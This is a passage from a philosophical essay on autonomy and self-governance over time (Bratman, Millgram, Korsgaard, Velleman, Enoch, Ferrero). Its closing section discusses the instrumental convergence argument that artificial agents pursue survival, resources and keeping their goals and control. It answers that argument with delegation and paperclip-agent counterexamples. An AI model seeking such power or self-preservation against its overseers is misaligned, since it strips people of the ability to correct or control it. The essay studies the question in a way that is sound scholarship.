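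Hedden also expects people who are rational at each moment to have generally coherent attitudes over time, as a by-product. This works for Frank because his evidence settles what he should believe. Nothing settles whether Greta should choose nursing or the farm, so she could be rational at every moment and still keep changing her mind forever. The review gives the example of finishing a bachelor's degree, which takes time and a fairly stable commitment to one subject. Hedden can say that students who keep changing subjects fail to get something they want, but it is harder to believe that they are not at all irrational in changing their minds.

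Even if Hedden is wrong, Greta may not need Bratman's end. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one norm applies over time, the norm of filling in the details of one's partial plans. Greta did this when she found someone to look after the dog. *A Reply to the Synchronist* defends norms that govern mental processes and argues that Hedden's case does not undermine them. Greta could presumably satisfy these norms too by thinking carefully about her journey.

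Altner proposes a stricter rule, that someone should reconsider an intention in the light of new information if and only if that information would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. Greta had no new information on Wednesday or Thursday, so on this view she should have left both decisions alone. But she could have done so without caring about her autonomy, if she simply wasn't in the habit of reopening questions. Altner's rule would therefore imply that she was irrational on both days without supporting REDSG. He also admits that he has no direct argument for his working assumption that the deliberation behind an intention explains why one ought to stick to it.

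### Lives in segments

Hedden thinks rationality concerns each moment separately, while Millgram works with longer units. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram describes human beings as "serial hyperspecializers", who specialize in one niche after another. Giraffes evolved long necks over many generations to eat from high branches, but people adapt by learning, and can learn again when they move on. *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers* (2009) makes a similar comparison with weeds, which spread from one niche to another. People combine this mobility with a specialist's close adaptation by selecting new goals and priorities for each new niche.

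A philosopher, for example, learns which journals and departments have prestige, and adopts policies to match. If she becomes a media consultant, these policies are no use to her. Millgram compares such policies to a spine, but thinks that each segment of a life usually has its own spine, and that normally no further policy joins the segments. Exceptions include the employee who switches from a professional policy to a domestic one on his way home every evening. He can have a policy for switching because the change is regular.

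Millgram's main example is a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. His policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making decisions about his life, and to keep politics out of his career. Now he has lost his post, his supervisor is advising him to wait for things to improve, and the rumours are about what happens to people who have been arrested. To save himself he must drop all these policies at once, though none of them gives him any grounds to do so. He has been "wrong all the way down", but when he leaves the country he is surely thinking for himself.

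A note in *Rational Planning Agency* calls this paper a "deep challenge" to Bratman's account of self-governance. Bratman might look for a more general plan that survives the change, as the law student's plan to get a degree survives her move to tort law. Millgram replies that nobody can have a well-considered policy for something nobody expects. There may be a policy that would deal with each emergency, but it doesn't follow that one policy would deal with them all. The professor presumably wanted to stay alive all along, so his flight has some basis in his old standpoint, but that wish could hardly guide him while he was refusing to act on rumours.

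If Millgram is right, rationality can't always favour keeping one's plans connected across a whole life, because less continuity is sometimes better. This does little to excuse Greta. Bratman's end concerns planned activities, and most of these, including everything she did that week, fit within a single segment. Bratman also accepts Sartre's thought that sometimes "the prior project collapses into the past" when a new one replaces it. Millgram, for his part, thinks the professor governs himself particularly well, and doesn't admire him for being indifferent to his autonomy. He thinks philosophers should explain how people can govern themselves by responding to the world, including to signals such as boredom and frustration.

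Greta gets more help from Millgram's review, where he compares Bratman's end to a desire that Thomas Nagel discussed in *The Possibility of Altruism*. Nagel argued that if only a prudential desire connected the stages of someone's life, it would not make them into one person who really lasts through time. One could similarly object that if Greta's Monday decision matters on Thursday only because she then wants to follow through, it stops mattering once she stops wanting to. Bratman can reply that her memories and intentions already make her one person, and that she needs the end only to govern herself in the face of temptation. But then she can fully be a continuing person without the end.

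### Capacities and surroundings

Jennifer M. Morton also defends the ecological approach in *Toward an Ecological Theory of the Norms of Practical Deliberation* (2011). On this kind of approach, how someone ought to deliberate depends on her abilities and her environment. Bratman cites Morton's paper alongside Grice's method of constructing imaginary creatures, which is a similar way to work out what would suit a creature with given abilities.

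Suppose two men are equally clever. One has a permanent job and a long lease, so he does well to plan months ahead. The other goes to a hiring yard at six every morning to find out whether and where he will work that day. He has learned that plans made months ahead nearly always fail, so he decides things late and doesn't much mind dropping a plan. It would be odd to call him less rational for this.

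Bratman limits his claim to agents with the right capacities, but the second man has those capacities and lacks only the surroundings in which they would be very useful. Bratman can point out that the end is conditional, so it would not require anything of this man when he had no long-term plans. That is true, but if the end would almost never affect what he does, it is hard to see why he should be at fault for lacking it.

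The approach could also help Bratman. If temptation is as common as he thinks, a concern that protects plans would suit planning agents in most human surroundings, including Greta's. But the case for the end would then depend on facts about human life, so rationality alone still wouldn't require it. Setiya's complaint about rule worship would also apply again, since a concern that suits most situations may not suit the one an agent is in.

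### What Greta can't repair

Bratman's supporters can reply that Greta loses something real on Thursday. Her attitudes in front of the television may be perfectly coherent, but that coherence doesn't connect her evening with the plan she made for it, and rearranging the attitudes she has at that moment couldn't make up for the missing connection.

Millgram would question whether such a connection amounts to autonomy. He thinks Bratman moves too quickly from the claim that policies hold a person together to the claim that they speak for her. Police forces help hold states together, but what the police endorse isn't necessarily what the state endorses.

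Even if Bratman is right about what self-governance over time consists in, and Greta therefore lacks it, she may not have lost anything she cares about. The reply may show that her life is missing something good, but the same is true of someone who never takes up the oboe, and on Bratman's own view missing a good of this kind is not a failure of rationality.

The reply is more effective if it appeals to something Greta wants. Suppose that, like the woman on her coffee break, she has to give up the one episode she would like to watch because she can't trust herself to stop there. Changing her attitudes at the start of the break would help only if it also changed what she did after the first episode. Her indifference to self-governance can then keep her from getting something she wants.

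An unreliable agent can often avoid the problems this causes her by setting an alarm or making a bet. When she can't, she has a reason to want to be reliable, but it is the same sort of reason she has to want a reliable car. If she could become reliable only by caring about self-governance for its own sake, she would even have a reason to make herself care. But this wouldn't show that not caring is irrational. If a rich man offered to pay her to love stamps, she would have a reason to make herself love them, but it wouldn't follow that she was irrational to find them dull.

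### Half-finished projects

People who keep dropping their plans also waste a lot of work. Suppose Greta builds bookcases in the evenings. Each bookcase takes ten evenings, and each evening's work is 8 units of trouble for her. A finished bookcase is worth 100 units to her and an unfinished one nothing, so she gains 100 − 80 = 20 by building one from start to finish.

After six evenings on an oak bookcase, she sees an equally good design in pine. She has ten evenings left before she moves house, enough to finish the oak one or build the pine one, but not both. Finishing the oak bookcase would take four more evenings, so it would gain her 100 − 32 = 68 from now on. The pine one would gain her only 20. The difference of 48 comes from the six extra evenings that the pine one needs. The six evenings she has already worked on the oak one also amount to 48, but they don't affect the comparison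 because she can't get them back either way.

So she has a good reason to stick to her plan, but it comes from how much work is left and has nothing to do with governing herself over time. If a neighbour had done the first six evenings' work and given her the oak bookcase half finished, the figures would be the same, though she would have no earlier plan to carry forward.

With other figures, she should give up the oak bookcase. If the pine one were worth 150 to her, it would gain her 150 − 80 = 70, against 68 for finishing the oak one, so she should switch. If she also had Bratman's end, with a weight of 5, it could raise the oak one to 73 and keep her working on it. If the pine one were worth 148, the two would tie at 68, and the costs would give her no reason to prefer either. Only a concern for carrying out her own plans would then count against switching, and the cost of abandoned work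 does not show that she should have that concern.

A *habit* of switching would be much worse. If Greta abandoned every bookcase after six evenings, then after thirty evenings she would have five unfinished ones and a loss of 240. If she finished each before starting the next, she would have three bookcases and a gain of 300 − 240 = 60. So she has good reason to adopt a policy of finishing what she starts, and she can do so because she plans when planning is worthwhile. The policy makes her a steadier person, but her reason for adopting it is purely instrumental.

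### Whether she can endorse her own norms

Greta might still be unable to endorse the norms she lives by if she thought about them. In a 2016 lecture on the reflective stability of planning agency, Bratman describes planning's contribution to our lives as both instrumental and constitutive. Greta recognises only the instrumental part. If this left her unable to endorse the plan norms, her way of life would be less stable than Kate's, and she might have to either acquire the end or give up the norms.

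Greta can say a good deal for them, because plans save her time and effort. In Millgram's review, a student called Timna plans to study for two hours and so needn't keep wondering about films or the gym. Plans can do this only if they are reasonably consistent and the planner doesn't constantly reconsider them. The *Précis* calls this a "two-tier pragmatic rationale", in which the usefulness of a general practice supports following it in particular cases. Bratman wants to include this rationale in his theory and add to it, but Greta can make do with it alone.

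The difference between them shows when a lapse is harmless. If Greta heard about Brunero's son and the rainy Saturday, she might say that his incoherence did not matter. Bratman could answer that she doesn't really endorse means-end coherence as a norm of *rationality*, because on some occasions she sees no reason to comply with it.

Greta can accept that description. She won't start making incoherent plans as a result, because she can seldom tell in advance which lapses will be harmless. She can reflect on her habits and still keep them, though she regards them as good habits rather than requirements that always give her a reason. She would need Bratman's end, or something like it, only if she also had to accept that every lapse matters. Raz and Kolodny deny that every lapse matters, so Bratman can't assume it in arguing that she needs the end.

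Someone may still feel sure that Greta is making a mistake. They could defend this by arguing that she already aims at autonomy without realising it, because nobody can act without aiming at it.

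## The view that all action aims at autonomy

If nobody can act without aiming at autonomy, Greta was already trying to govern herself when she bought the train ticket and when she turned on the snooker. She may govern herself badly, but she has autonomy as an end, so nobody has to persuade her to adopt it. This view would remove the contingency that Bratman concedes.

The view is a form of *constitutivism*. Enoch (2011) uses this name in *Shmagency revisited* for attempts to ground normativity in the norms, standards, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency. An aim is constitutive of an activity if nobody who lacks the aim counts as doing the activity. For example, a child who slides chess pieces around because she likes the noise isn't playing chess, even badly.

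According to Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, constitutivists have to show both that the norms they want follow from what agency is, and that we cannot but be agents. For autonomy, the argument would go like this:

1. Whoever acts aims at governing itself.
2. An aim sets a standard, by which the attempt to achieve it succeeds or fails.
3. Being an agent is not optional in the way that playing chess is.
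4. So the standard of self-government applies to every agent, whatever else it cares about.

Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman defend different versions of premise 1, and David Enoch's objection is aimed at premise 3.

### Korsgaard on acting as a whole

When a doctor taps Greta's knee, her leg swings, but she hasn't kicked anything. Korsgaard (*Self-Constitution*, 2009) thinks an account of action has to explain this difference between what a person does and what merely happens in her. Suppose Greta's craving for a cigarette makes her light one simply because it is stronger than her other desires. Its strength explains which desire moved her, but not why lighting the cigarette is something *she* did.

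Plato's *Republic* suggests an answer by comparing the soul with a city. If a mob of citizens attacks a neighbouring town, their city hasn't gone to war. If the assembly votes for war by the procedure in the constitution, then the whole city has gone to war, including the people who voted against it. Tamar Schapiro discusses the comparison in a symposium on Velleman's work by Clark, Schapiro and colleagues (2014), in *Special Issue VII*, of the journal *Abstracta*. She takes Plato's point to be that the sources of authority within a person must be unified, so that whatever she does carries her authority as a whole agent. Korsgaard builds on the same comparison, and her argument goes roughly as follows:

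1. A movement is an action only if it is attributable to the agent, and not just to something in her or acting on her.
2. It is attributable to the agent only if it comes from her as a whole.
3. A human being isn't automatically a whole in this sense, because she has many impulses and can step back from any of them.
4. She makes herself a whole by choosing on principles that speak for all of her.
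5. So in acting she is trying to make herself into the author of what she does, which Korsgaard calls *self-constitution*.
6. An agent who succeeds in this governs herself, so every action aims at autonomy.

By "autonomy" Korsgaard means Kant's autonomy of the will, which requires more than having a standpoint of one's own. She argues that a reason can't apply to one occasion alone. If Greta treated the snooker as a reason to stay in tonight and in no other case, her choice would be nothing more than the wish to watch, and there would be no Greta who had chosen between that wish and her others. This supports the claim that agents need principles that cover more than one case. It doesn't show that everyone could adopt those principles as law, since the swindler's principles are also general. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) asks a similar question, whether the nature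 of practical commitment gives us a reason not to be insincere, and criticises both Korsgaard's and Velleman's accounts. But the claim that all action aims at self-government doesn't depend on deriving morality from it.

Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who follows every impulse he has and gets nothing he sets out to get. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless, so he goes for a walk. A book in a shop catches his eye, but before he finds it he meets a friend and goes with him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, and he goes home before the beer comes, in too much pain to study.

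Greta does better than Jeremy, but perhaps only because she had fewer distractions. Ferrero notes that Korsgaard considers a merely conditional commitment to one's own unity a defect of agency. If Korsgaard is right, she can criticise Greta in a way that Bratman can't. She can say that Greta is trying to be one agent but does so only when there is nothing she would rather watch on television, and not merely that Greta lacks a concern that it would be good for her to have.

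The argument relies heavily on premise 2. Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't take the drug as a whole person, since he is opposed to taking it. But he may save up for it, cross town and haggle over the price, and these look like actions. Korsgaard replies that actions can be defective. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one, because houses are for shelter. Similarly, the addict's action would be a poor attempt at self-constitution. This also answers the common worry that constitutivism leaves no room to criticize anyone for falling short of its standard, since anyone who did would not be an agent at all.

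We can tell that the builder of the leaking house was trying to make a shelter, because he put a roof on it. It is less clear that the addict was trying to unify himself as well as get the drug. Korsgaard's view requires that he was trying to do both, and the fact that it would have been better if he had been unified doesn't show that he was trying to be.

### Velleman on making sense to oneself

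Velleman starts from a simpler contrast. A widower bursts into tears at the sink before he has even noticed that he is crying. After a minute he realises what has upset him, sits down, and lets himself have a good cry. Velleman thinks that the man was at first just overcome but is now doing something, although his grief is the same. The argument has these steps:

1. Behaviour becomes action when the person is in control of it.
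2. The widower gains control when he understands why he is crying, and goes on because crying makes sense to him.
3. So action is behaviour guided by an aim of doing what makes sense to oneself.
4. Conscious control of one's own behaviour is autonomy.
5. So all action aims at autonomy.

Step 4 comes from Velleman's essay *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), where he describes the aim as autonomy. In later work he usually speaks of intelligibility or self-understanding.

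An action makes sense to someone, as Velleman uses the phrase, if he can explain it by his own motives, habits and character. It need not be right or sensible. Velleman thinks the aim of making sense is second-order, meaning that it affects how people act on their other motives. The widower cries because he is grieving, not in order to understand himself, but the aim affects how he acts on his grief. Velleman compares it with efficiency, which nobody can pursue on its own. A cook who chops onions efficiently wants chopped onions, and also wants to chop them without wasted effort.

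On this theory, a reason for an action is a consideration that indicates the action would make sense. Velleman thinks this one account explains four features of action, all of which the widower's first tears lacked: we know what we are doing, it is up to us whether we do it, we can commit to it in advance, and we do it for reasons.

Velleman also appeals to social psychology. People who are induced by experimenters to say something often come to believe it, and people who are led to think they feel a certain emotion tend to show it. He takes this as evidence that people have a drive to keep their behaviour and their view of themselves in agreement. But this evidence is about human beings, and a claim about what action *is* has to hold for every possible agent.

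Philip Clark questions whether the theory gives all agents a shared aim, even if it is otherwise correct. Anyone searching for her keys wants to find her keys, and anyone searching for a dog wants to find the dog. It doesn't follow that everyone who searches wants to find the same thing, or that they all have a general desire to find things. Similarly, someone cooking shrimp Alfredo may be trying to make sense *in his cooking* while he sighs without noticing it. Each action could come with its own aim of making sense, even if there is no single aim that all agents share.

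Velleman replies that the aim must guide the cook before he has decided what to do. When he is choosing between shrimp and an omelette, he can't yet be guided by an aim that is only about cooking shrimp. He wants to do whichever makes more sense, so his aim must be more general. This is a good reply to Clark's example, but Clark could make the same objection about choices. Perhaps each choice comes with its own aim of picking the option that makes more sense, and no single aim is common to them all. Velleman's further answer is that we want to understand the world in general, and we are part of it. That is plausible, but it again relies on what people happen to be like.

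Clark suggests that Velleman could settle for a motive that humans can't help having. Velleman does claim that the aim is natural for humans as well as constitutive of agency, and that people can opt out of it only for a while, by daydreaming or going to sleep. But if he defended only the claim about human nature, the aim would be deeply rooted yet contingent, which is what Bratman says about the end of self-governance.

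Making sense to oneself is also somewhat different from governing oneself over time. Schapiro describes someone who sets out determined to mark a stack of papers and finds after an hour that she has only answered emails and shopped online. She might naturally say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" Velleman agrees that this loss of clarity is what goes wrong when people are weak-willed. But when Greta turned on the snooker, she knew exactly what she was doing. Her love of snooker and her readiness to drop plans explained it. Doing her tax return would have made sense too, since she had planned it, but it isn't obvious that it would have made *more* sense for a person like her.

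Velleman could say that a person's character is partly up to her. He thinks that people can sometimes become brave by first believing that they are, because they then act to match the belief. If Greta came to see herself as reliable, watching the snooker would look out of character, and the same aim would push her towards finishing her tax return. But the aim doesn't give her a reason to see herself that way, because she is already intelligible to herself as she is.

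### Why be an agent?

Suppose that Greta accepts premise 1 anyway. She agrees that nobody can act without aiming at autonomy, but asks why she should act. Enoch (2006) made this objection famous in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but lacking whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. Faced with Korsgaard's argument, the shmagent grants that it may not count as an agent and replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent".

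The rules of chess determine how someone should move a knight only if she has a reason to play chess, and that reason can't come from the rules. Enoch thinks agency is the same. If so, the aim of autonomy binds only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from something other than the nature of agency. Enoch doesn't deny that such a reason exists, but he concludes that constitutivism can't be the whole explanation of what we ought to do. Looking for the aim in a wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents wouldn't help, because one could imagine a being that lacked that activity's aim too.

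Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is *inescapable*. He uses "agency" to mean the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to what one takes to be reasons, and to ask for and give such reasons. Agency has the largest "jurisdiction" of any activity, since playing chess, giving up chess and wondering whether to take up bridge are all exercises of it. It is also *closed* under reflection. Considering whether agency is worth having involves considering reasons, which is itself an exercise of agency, whereas a person can consider whether chess is worth playing without playing it.

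Anyone who sincerely asks "Why should I be an agent?" is already exercising agency. A being indifferent to reasons could not ask for one. If it recited Enoch's speech, it would only be repeating sounds, as a parrot does.

Ferrero allows that people can leave agency. They fall asleep without meaning to, and sometimes they decide to sleep and take a pill. But someone who takes the pill has thought about whether there is reason to, and has taken the necessary means to sleep, so she acts by the standards of agency until it works.

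Enoch had also imagined a shmagent who can't get out of agency but takes part grudgingly, without accepting its aims as his own. A man forced to play chess at gunpoint, for example, may make all the right moves without caring about checkmate, ready to cheat as soon as it would help him. Ferrero points out that this man is only pretending to play chess, but that pretending is itself something he really does. So although one can pretend to play chess without playing it, one can't intentionally pretend to act without acting, because the pretending is already an action.

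### Whether being unable to opt out supplies a reason

In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch answers that this treats the sceptic too much like an opponent who loses if he has no position to argue from. Suppose a philosopher argues in a paper that writing papers corrupts the mind and that philosophers should write only books. Her choice of format is embarrassing, but if her argument is good, people who write papers still have a problem. Similarly, agents themselves face the question of why agency should matter, and showing that a shmagent couldn't ask it doesn't answer it.

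Enoch also describes a grudging patriot, who thinks that patriotism is unjustified but can't help caring how his country does in the Davis Cup. Someone who tells him that he does care is right. But he can still ask whether he should care, and his inability to stop doesn't answer that question.

The patriot shows that being psychologically unable to give up an aim is no reason to endorse it. This would be a serious problem for a constitutivist who relied on human nature, but it is less of a problem for Ferrero. The patriot can judge his patriotism by standards that have nothing to do with patriotism, such as fairness to other countries, whereas nobody can judge agency without using the standards by which agents assess reasons. But Ferrero distinguishes closure under reflection from *stability* under reflection, and grants that there may be no guarantee that agency can validate itself. An agent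 who uses agency's own standards to ask whether to remain an agent might find no good answer.

Some defenders of constitutivism think that an agent doesn't need a reason to be one. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can ground reasons for agents even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father has reasons to feed his child even if he had no reason to become a father. Enoch could say that a father's reasons come from morality and not from what fatherhood is, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that someone can have reasons within a role without having had a reason to take it up. Silverstein also denies that the authority of agency's norm depends on agency validating itself. On his view, the norm has authority because there is no standpoint outside agency from which to ask what one ought to do.

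Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but objects that this overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to come in. Ferrero would deny that such beings could consider anything in the relevant sense. Leffler also objects to the suggestion that we ought to be agents because agency is valuable. He argues that it leaves unclear how much we ought to care about that value, and therefore also leaves unclear the norms that depend on it.

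The outcome of this dispute may not matter much for the question about autonomy. Ferrero defends constitutivism in general, using only a description of agency that all constitutivists accept, and doesn't try to show that agents aim at self-constitution or at making sense to themselves. In a note, he allows that the shmagent would raise a different and weaker problem if the target were one theory's conception of agency. Greta is a good example of that version. She has no wish to stand outside agency, and she spends all week responding to reasons, such as the price of a train ticket and the needs of her dog. She can ask why she should be Korsgaard's kind of agent, with an unconditional commitment to her own unity, when she already acts for reasons without it. Inescapability in Ferrero's sense doesn't answer her question, because she can escape Korsgaard's further requirement and still be asking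 for reasons.

### An aim that everyone already has

If every action aims at autonomy, then Helen aimed at it when she stopped at one glass, and Oscar aimed at it when he went on drinking. Since they share this aim, it can't explain why Helen keeps her resolutions and Oscar doesn't. It also seems unable to explain why Oscar should want more autonomy than he has. Telling him to aim at autonomy would be pointless, because on this view he already does so whenever he acts.

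Constitutivists can reply that an agent can have an aim without achieving it. Most philosophers who think that belief aims at truth also accept that many beliefs are false. Someone who learns that a belief of hers is probably false can see that something is wrong with it without acquiring a new desire for truth. Similarly, Oscar's drinking may fall short of a standard he was already trying to meet. So a universal aim can explain why a particular action is defective, as long as the aim is demanding enough that actions can fail to achieve it.

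It is harder to explain why anyone should seek more autonomy. Velleman insists that the constitutive aim of belief is to believe things only if they are true, not to collect as many truths as possible. Likewise, a rational agent aims to do things only if they make sense, not to do as many intelligible things as he can. Martin, for example, said yes to the job, flat and football team that happened to come along. He is easy-going and likes to be asked, so saying yes made perfect sense to him. The aim Velleman describes favours the more intelligible of two open options, but it gives Martin no reason to look for options nobody has offered him, or to take charge of the general direction of his life.

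Korsgaard's standard is more demanding, because an agent can be more or less unified, and Martin might be less unified than he could be. But the more demanding the standard is, the less plausible it is that everyone who acts is trying to meet it. Greta and Martin already satisfy any aim weak enough that no agent lacks it, such as responding to reasons in some way or other, and they could apparently do without any aim strong enough to count against the way they live.

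Setiya raises a general form of the objection, arguing that the constitutive features of agency are too minimal to yield substantive norms. Ferrero mentions this objection but sets it aside in his defence of constitutivism, so he leaves open whether premise 1 could be true in a sense that would make any difference to Greta.

### An end for planning agents

Bratman's position lies between constitutivism and the view that autonomy is one good among others. He thinks that self-governance is an end of a particular kind of planning agent, not of agents as such.

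This protects him from Enoch's objection in its original form. If someone asks why she should be a planning agent, Bratman can answer, as he does for Kate, by describing what planning contributes to her life. He doesn't have to show that the question makes no sense. The end can also be a demanding one, because he doesn't need to show that everyone who acts has it, including someone like Oscar who picks up a glass. The disadvantage is that Bratman can't tell someone who lacks the end that she has had it all along.

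Ferrero has suggested elsewhere that a theory like Bratman's can still put pressure on sceptics by showing how much they stand to lose. Planning supports long projects, shared activities and self-government together, so a sceptic can't easily reject one part of the package and keep the rest. This argument works better against someone who wants to give up planning than against Greta, who keeps nearly the whole package and lacks only the non-instrumental concern that Bratman adds.

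In his review of Bratman's 2018 book, Millgram notes that this concern plays the same structural role as the desire, in Velleman's theory, to know what one is doing. Both are always present alongside whatever else the agent cares about, and either can sway her choice. This resemblance raises the question of whether Bratman needs a separate end or could use Velleman's.

The two philosophers took this up in a 2021 symposium on the book in the journal *Inquiry*. Velleman contrasted Bratman's account with his own view that intelligibility is the constitutive aim of action. He also offered a conception of the plan norms that was inspired by W. V. Quine, and commented on method in the philosophy of action. Bratman replied that Velleman's constitutive aim differs in important ways from the grounding role he himself gives to the end of self-governance over time.

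Helen's evening shows that Velleman's aim of intelligibility and Bratman's end need not favour the same choice. If she has more wine, she can easily explain that she wanted it and that people often drink more than they planned to at parties. If she stops, she can explain that by her resolution. Intelligibility may therefore not favour either choice, whereas Bratman's end favours stopping. The theories also differ in that Helen would still act and plan without Bratman's end, but nothing she did would be an action without Velleman's aim.

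Quine compared our beliefs to a web, in which a surprise at the edge can lead us to make changes almost anywhere, and he advised disturbing the web as little as we can. One could extend this to plans by treating consistency and stability as ways of keeping a single web of plans in order. This advice is close to Bratman's modest plan conservatism, and it doesn't appeal to self-governance. But Kolodny could then ask why an orderly web is good. Velleman can answer that an agent finds herself harder to understand when her plans conflict, and on his view she can't help wanting to understand herself. Bratman's answer will motivate her only if she cares about governing herself.

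In *Normativity and self-relations*, Levy (2014) criticises both philosophers for trying to explain normativity by a relation that a person bears to herself. The problem is easiest to see when someone else is involved. If Greta forgets to ask her neighbour about the dog and it goes unfed, it seems odd to say that what matters is her failure to govern herself or to make sense to herself. Both philosophers can answer that failing to take the means to her own plan is one fault and neglecting the dog is another. That is fair, but it also suggests that a person can have good reasons to do a great deal before the question of her own autonomy comes up.

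## Whether a rational agent would pursue its autonomy

Suppose Greta has a reason to govern her own life. Whether it follows that she will try to do so if she is rational depends on where the reason comes from.

On the ends-based model, Helen has a reason to govern herself over time because she cares about doing so. We can fairly easily infer from this reason how she will act, since anyone who has such a reason also has the concern that would move her to act on it. Greta doesn't care about governing herself over time, so on this model she has no such reason, and we can't infer what she will do.

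If Raz is right that reasons come from what is valuable, Greta may have a reason to govern her life whether or not she cares about doing so. But that reason may not move her, either because she has never noticed it or because she has noticed it and is indifferent. Her attitudes can be coherent in both cases, as Ruth's were when she overlooked her reason to ask about a lower dose.

If Greta *believed* that she ought, all things considered, to take charge of her life, but had no intention of doing so, many philosophers would call her incoherent, because they think structural rationality requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do. This requirement would apply because of her belief, so she would be just as incoherent if the belief were false. If she merely had a reason to take charge, or thought that other considerations outweighed it, she could carry on as before without being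 incoherent.

Structural rationality therefore lets us predict what Greta will do from what she already wants and believes, but not that she will want autonomy. We need a richer notion of rationality to predict that, such as the one Wright and Sparks (2023) defend for artificial agents in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They think such agents should reason about which ends to have as well as how to achieve them, and should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends. In their view, a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent.

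An agent that is rational in this richer sense will adopt autonomy as an end if it has good enough reason to. But we could predict this of a particular agent only if we knew that the reason is strong enough and that the agent responds to reasons of this kind. We can't infer either from its coherence or its skill at finding means.

Bratman's norm REDSG falls between the two notions because it adds one particular end to the demands of coherence. If he is right, a planning agent that can govern itself over time and has no rational faults will care about doing so. Most agents have some rational faults, though, and one of Oscar's is not caring about self-governance over time.

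### What an agent with Bratman's end would do

An agent that has self-governance as an end may still do less about it than "pursue" suggests. People who pursue wealth usually want more of it, but the end Bratman describes doesn't favour maximising self-governance, so it gives Helen no reason to give up naps.

Agnes Callard and Jennifer Morton put to Bratman a case in which a person fails to govern herself at one time, and the failure leads to changes that help her govern herself later. Suppose that Helen gives in to a friend's nagging and signs up for a sailing course against her better judgement, and the course makes her a much steadier person. If she wanted to maximise her self-governance, she would have a reason to give in. Bratman replies in a note that the later self-governance begins after the lapse, though one might loosely date it from the lapse. Unlike the aim of maximising self-governance,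 Bratman's end gives Helen no reason to give in, because it supports only choices in which she also governs herself at the time.

Her other ends can also outweigh it, as her wish for more wine might have done at the party. If she has planned to paint her kitchen this weekend and an old friend invites her to the coast, she may care more about seeing her friend than about sticking to her plan.

Bratman's end also applies only within plans already under way. If Helen has nothing planned for August, it gives her no reason to fill the month with projects, or to work out what she wants from the next ten years. Martin could acquire this end and still say yes to whatever job, flat or football team came along next, though he would be a little more reluctant to abandon what he had started.

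This is very different from seeking power. Someone has more power, roughly, when she can bring about a wider range of outcomes. If Helen inherited a fortune, she could do many more things, but her choices on Monday would be no better connected with her choices on Thursday. She might even govern herself less well over time, since she would have more chances to shuffle. Bratman's end can lead her to resist interference. If her landlord tries to stop her halfway through painting the kitchen, carrying on with her plan may involve standing up to him. But she needs only enough control to finish the kitchen.

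The end is also compatible with depending on other people. For example, a violinist may play softly at a certain bar because the conductor told her to. She intends the orchestra to play the symphony together, and knows this is possible only if somebody sets the volume for everyone. The instruction fills in a detail of a plan she already has, much as Anna's choice of a bus fills in her plan to see the dentist. By complying, the violinist acts from her own standpoint and carries out her plan. If she played as loudly as she liked, she would be more independent for a moment but would act against her own intention.

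If she hated the orchestra and played only because her father made her, the same instruction would not fit into any plan she accepted. So an agent that cares about governing itself need not object to being asked to do things, but it has to pay attention to whether its own standpoint supports what others ask of it.

### Control as a means

Writers on artificial intelligence have reached a stronger conclusion without assuming that an agent cares about autonomy for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some things are useful for almost any goal, so we can expect intelligent agents to pursue them even if we know nothing about what they ultimately want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, which include survival, resources, information, keeping one's options open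 and keeping one's final goals, which, like Bratman's ends, are things an agent wants for their own sake.

If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares final goals to the destinations of drivers. They are all going to different places, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. Applied to an agent's control over itself, the argument goes like this:

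1. Whatever an agent's final goals are, it is usually more likely to achieve them if it still has them later and can still act on them.
2. A rational agent takes the means to its goals.
3. So a rational agent will usually try to keep its goals and its control over its later choices.

Even Greta could accept this argument, since she does care about her brother and her dog. But it gives her a reason to value control only as far as control is useful to her, and control isn't always useful to her.

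Suppose that she wants next year's tax return to arrive on time and doesn't mind how this happens. Suppose also that she has a 90% chance of success if she does it herself, and a 95% chance if she hands it over irrevocably to an accountant. The reasoning that was supposed to favour keeping control now favours giving it up. If the penalty for a late return is £100, and we ignore the accountant's fee, her expected loss is £10 if she does the job herself and £5 if she delegates it. She should keep the job only if being in control is worth more than £5 to her for its own sake, and the argument gives no reason to think she values it that way at all.

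A defender of the argument can say that delegates are rarely so dependable. Suppose that an honest accountant would file the return on time in 98% of cases, and a crooked one in 20%. If *p* is the probability that Greta's accountant is honest, her chance of success by delegating is

0.98*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*),

which is higher than 0.90 only if *p* is above about 0.9. An agent surrounded by others who want different things will therefore often do better to rely on itself. This is an important point, and it may well be true of many agents. But it depends on whom the agent has to deal with, so we can't learn it just from the fact that the agent is rational.

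If Greta delegates a job but keeps the power to take it back, that power can only help her, provided that keeping it takes no resources and she uses it sensibly. But Ulysses got past the Sirens because he had given up the power to change course. Protecting a goal, in his case getting home, can therefore require giving up control over a later choice, even though the argument recommends keeping both.

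Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent who would even pay to keep her later self ignorant. She wants only paperclips, and she will later have the chance to hand one over. An infallible predictor who has studied her program has already predicted whether she will, and if he predicted that she would, he has given her 100 paperclips. Unless she pays him 90 paperclips now, he will tell her his prediction before she chooses. She can see that once she knows it, she will have nothing to gain by handing over the paperclip, so she will keep it. He will have foreseen this, and she will end up with nothing. If she pays for ignorance, then on one leading theory of rational choice she will hand the paperclip over, because doing so is good evidence that she has already received the 100. She will then end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips.

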